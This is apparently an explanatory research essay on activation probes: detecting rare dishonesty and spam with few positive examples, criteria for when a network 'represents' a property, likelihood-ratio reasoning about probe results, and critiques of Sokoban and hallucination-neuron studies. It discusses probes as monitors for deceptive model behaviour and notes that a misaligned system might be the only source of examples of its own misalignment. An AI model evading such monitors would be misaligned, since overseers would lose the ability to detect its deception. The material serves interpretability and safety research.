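The behaviour that developers most want to detect may be rare, so they might have thousands of examples of a model acting normally and only two or three of it deceiving someone. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether having many normal examples can make up for having few of the rare behaviour. They fitted 13 types of probe to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers under pressure with Llama-3.3-70B.

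With 1 to 10 positive examples, probes trained on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) did better than probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best types of probe, AUC was higher by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The advantage almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. A plausible explanation is that training on many negatives captures how much normal examples vary, so the probe is less likely to rely on an accidental feature of the few positives. An average over all 13 types of probe might look different.

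Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails. Doubling the positives with these emails raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold with generated emails made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the language model's writing style.

The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to a new source. When probes fitted to 1 to 10 spam emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUC slightly but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points.

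*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) helps explain when a few examples are enough. Checkervarty fitted probes to synthetic conversations and measured how many they needed to achieve half of their eventual improvement. The median was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations and 22 for detecting harmful replies, but 164 for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Within any single kind of conversation, the probes all needed roughly 7 to 11 examples. But probes fitted to one kind differed in how well they worked on the other kinds, with an AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following. Three examples of deception might therefore be enough if all deception looks alike in the activations, but far too few if it doesn't.

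Tyagi and Heimersheim note limits on how far their results extend. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and they probed only one layer of each model. Some of their synthetic emails were nearly identical. For a new kind of misalignment, the misaligned system might be the only one able to write more examples, and developers could not easily check whether those examples were genuine.

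## What a positive or negative probe result supports

Researchers often describe a successful probe by saying the network "represents" the property. The word can mean very little in machine learning, where people use it for any intermediate activation. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for a state that stands in for something and helps to explain what the system does. The stricter sense matters for planners, because anyone who says a network represents its next five moves usually means to explain those moves.

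### Criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property while it performs a task:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
- *Use.* The network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* An activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on a particular input.

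The information criterion requires a probe for the property to have a low enough penalty on held-out data. To test for use, researchers edit an activation so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties give the same readings. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, they move the probes' readings towards the true label, again without changing the readings for other properties, and check whether the output improves.

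In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The suspicion is well supported if BERT classifies the sentence as grammatical after its activations are edited so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun.

These tests are idealised. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property, so Harding requires an edit to work on every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble those layers. Exact linear erasure comes close to meeting this requirement for linear probes, but nobody can list all the other properties that an edit should leave unchanged.

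Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. A network can't be wrong about its future moves if its activations carry no information about them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state can carry only true information, so misrepresentation requires more than carrying information.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that other notions of information need not rule out error. Mutual information, for instance, is an average over many cases, so it allows errors in individual ones.

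Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation because success also depends on how a system uses what it represents. Someone who consistently misreads an accurate map gets lost, while a driver who stays on the highways does well with a map that is accurate only about highways. This is a good reason not to equate error with failure, but anyone who wants to predict an agent's moves from its activations still needs to know when those activations are wrong.

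The success of a suitably small probe does not show that a trained network with fixed weights can exploit the information, because the network's later layers may ignore what the probe reads. Yetman also treats the probe's success as enough, but showing that the network can exploit the information requires an edit, which Yetman recommends elsewhere in the paper.

### How a network could misrepresent its own moves

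Suppose a probe decodes "right" from a Sokoban network's activations for a distant square, but the agent later pushes the box up from there. The probe may have misread the plan, or the agent may have changed it. A changed plan isn't necessarily an error, just as a shopping list isn't false because the shopper bought something else. A plan can be both a forecast, which is supposed to fit the world, and an instruction, which the world is supposed to be made to fit. Yetman makes a related distinction between kinds of state and limits his account to those that are supposed to fit the world.

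The true label is whatever the agent later does, which complicates Harding's test. If researchers change the entry to "up" and this makes the agent push up, they have shown only that the entry works as an instruction.

To show that the agent made a mistaken forecast, researchers need to find an earlier decision that relied on it. Suppose the probed entry for a box reads "right" at the start of a level, and the agent spends six moves clearing space on the right but then pushes the box up, every time it plays the level. The researchers can replay the level with the entry set to "up" during the opening moves only. If the agent skips the clearing, still pushes the box up and finishes sooner, its original opening relied on a false forecast of its own move. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect, and several probes should agree on the original reading.

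The edits that helped a Sokoban agent through blocked corridors came fairly close to this test. But they changed the plan the agent carried out, so they are evidence that its plan was incomplete, not that its forecast was false.

### Evidence as a ratio of likelihoods

How strongly a probe result supports a claim depends on how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the claim's odds before the result by this ratio gives its odds after the result.

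All the figures in the following example are invented. Before any probing, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a network holds a plan. A probe for future moves would succeed with probability 0.9 if the network holds a plan and 0.6 if it doesn't. The second figure is high because the board alone may reveal much of the route. If the probe succeeds, the probability of a plan becomes

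(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The researcher then edits the activations along the probe's direction. This would change the later moves as predicted with probability 0.7 if there is a plan and 0.1 if there isn't. If the edit works, the probability becomes

(0.39 × 0.7) / (0.39 × 0.7 + 0.61 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82

The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the probe and 7 for the intervention, so the intervention is much stronger evidence. Better controls would also strengthen the evidence from the probe. If success also required beating a probe on the raw board, its probability might be 0.8 under the hypothesis and 0.2 otherwise, and the probe alone would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.63.

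Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent given whether the network holds a plan. That is doubtful when the edit uses the probe's own direction. If such an edit can work only when the probe has succeeded, a working edit already implies a successful probe, and including the probe's ratio counts the same evidence twice. The correct calculation then uses only the intervention's ratio of 7, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.75 instead of 0.82. The researcher could avoid this problem by estimating the intervention's two probabilities only for networks on which the probe has succeeded.

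Treating repeated probes as independent evidence can cause a much larger error. If probes on ten layers all succeed, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability of a plan from 0.3 to 0.96. But all ten layers may hold the same information about the board, and then ten successes are hardly better evidence than one.

### What a failed probe supports

In the same example, the probe fails with probability 0.1 if there is a plan and 0.4 if there isn't, so a failure would lower the probability of a plan from 0.3 to about 0.10. This large drop depends on the assumption that the probe would find nine plans in ten. If the probe instead failed with probability 0.6 when there is a plan and 0.8 when there isn't, a failure would lower the probability only to 0.24.

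Early researchers were often less cautious about negative results. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues as writing that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion but allowed that the property might be encoded in a form that isn't useful. Yetman considers a single failed probe poor evidence of absence, and compares it to a child who can't follow scavenger hunt clues that an adult could solve.

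Besides absence, a probe can fail for several reasons, and researchers can check for each of them:

- *A non-linear code.* A small non-linear probe, with the same baselines, may succeed where a linear one fails.
- *The wrong layer or position.* Researchers can probe every layer, and combine several positions in case the information is spread out.
- *The wrong labels.* Relabelling the discs was enough to let linear probes read Othello-GPT's board.
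- *Too little data.* If the held-out score is still rising as the researchers add examples, the probe hasn't yet reached its limit.
- *Poor fitting.* *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that results also depend on the optimiser and the probe's starting weights. It proposes analysing how the labelled activations are arranged in space, without training a classifier.

If the same method easily reads a property that the layer is known to contain, and that is about as rare and complicated as the one it failed to find, this positive control also makes a general fault in the method less likely.

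Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because a network may have two mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a grease fire, when either would have burned it down. Disabling each mechanism separately and then both together can reveal the redundancy.

### The pacing probe

A negative result from Sokoban shows how hard it is to infer that a network doesn't represent something. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether the agent was pacing (walking in a cycle). They concluded that the network does not represent being in a cycle, although the probe's F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always guessing "yes".

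The probe's F1 is low partly because cycles are rare. Always guessing "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of steps that belong to cycles, so its F1 of 12.8% implies a share of about 6.8%. At that share, a probe that caught 77% of cycle steps and wrongly flagged 23% of the others would have an F1 of about 31%. The real probe may have made a different mixture of errors, but its score is compatible with a fair ability to tell the two kinds of step apart.

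Another problem is that the training data excluded the first five steps of each game, when most cycles on medium levels begin. The probe may therefore have had few examples of the pacing it was meant to help explain. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable. If the labels included those cycles, the same class covered both stalling for time and having no useful move left.

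The label may also not match what the network represents. A step belongs to a cycle only if the agent later returns to where it was, and the network may work without predicting that. It might instead represent that its plan is incomplete, and a probe for that could succeed where the pacing probe did badly.

Taufeeque and colleagues may still be right. Similar linear probes read box directions well, so their general method worked. The agent could also pace without any record of doing so, if it keeps walking until it has planned some push strongly enough. But the probe result adds little support, because it shows only that a linear probe could detect cycles somewhat better than a constant guess. There was no baseline probe on the board, so even that success may come from the position rather than from anything the network has computed.

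A better test would include the opening steps, separate early pacing from circling in lost positions, and compare the probe with one given only the board. If a probe then succeeded, researchers could change the agent's activations to raise the probe's output and see whether the agent started to circle.

### Detecting a property and locating it

Researchers can also overinterpret a successful probe as showing where a network holds a property. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons in language models detect and influence hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers. They fitted probes to 348,160 neurons in the small model Gemma 3 4B, using an L1 penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. Each probe kept four to ten neurons. AUC ranged from 0.63 on open-domain questions to 0.97 on biomedical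 ones.

The evidence for which neurons carried the signal was much weaker than the evidence that the signal was present. Nineteen of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the probe had not selected, and an L1 penalty tends to pick one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. A probe with a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the original selection among its top neurons.

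The evidence that these neurons influence the answers is also modest. Switching off nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop seems specific to the selected neurons.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used an L1 penalty for their Sokoban probes, so the probes' weights alone could not have established which channels hold the plan. To support that claim, the researchers had to examine the channels and the connections between them.

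### Matching the claim to the evidence

Harding's criteria concern one task at a time. Yetman objects that if someone has a map of Toronto, it should help to explain any journey they make in the city. His alternative requires behaviour to be robust, meaning that it survives small changes in conditions, but he accepts that nobody can set a universal standard for how robust it must be.

McCoy and colleagues found that BERT often judged one sentence to follow from another just because they shared the same words. This shortcut works on many common datasets but fails on ones designed to expose it. On the common datasets, a probe for "follows from" could succeed, and editing activations along the probe's direction could change BERT's answers, even if the probe only detected shared words. Anyone making a claim about new cases therefore has to state which kinds of case researchers have tested.

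The table gives the minimum evidence each claim needs, with example wording for a Sokoban network. The rows run roughly from weaker to stronger claims, but a network can use information that nobody has located.

| Claim | Least evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A held-out score clearly above that of the same kind of probe on the raw input | "A linear probe reads future pushes from this layer better than from the board." |
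| This property and not a known proxy | The score holds up where the property and the proxy give different answers | "The probe tracks future pushes, not just nearby walls." |
| Used | Edits change behaviour as predicted, and random edits of the same size do so much less often | "The network uses this information to choose its moves on these levels." |
| Held as a plan | Readings predict several later moves, and changing the stored entries in advance changes those moves | "The network holds a plan and acts on it on these levels." |
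| Misrepresented | The probe is accurate in general, and correcting one reading improves a decision that relied on it | "Here the network wrongly represents its own later move." |
| Located in particular units | Repeated selection finds the same units, and editing them has effects that editing correlated units lacks | "These channels store the plan." |
| Governs behaviour in new cases | Edits have the predicted effects in kinds of case that played no part in fitting the probe or designing the edit | "The plan also determines the network's moves on larger levels of the kinds tested." |
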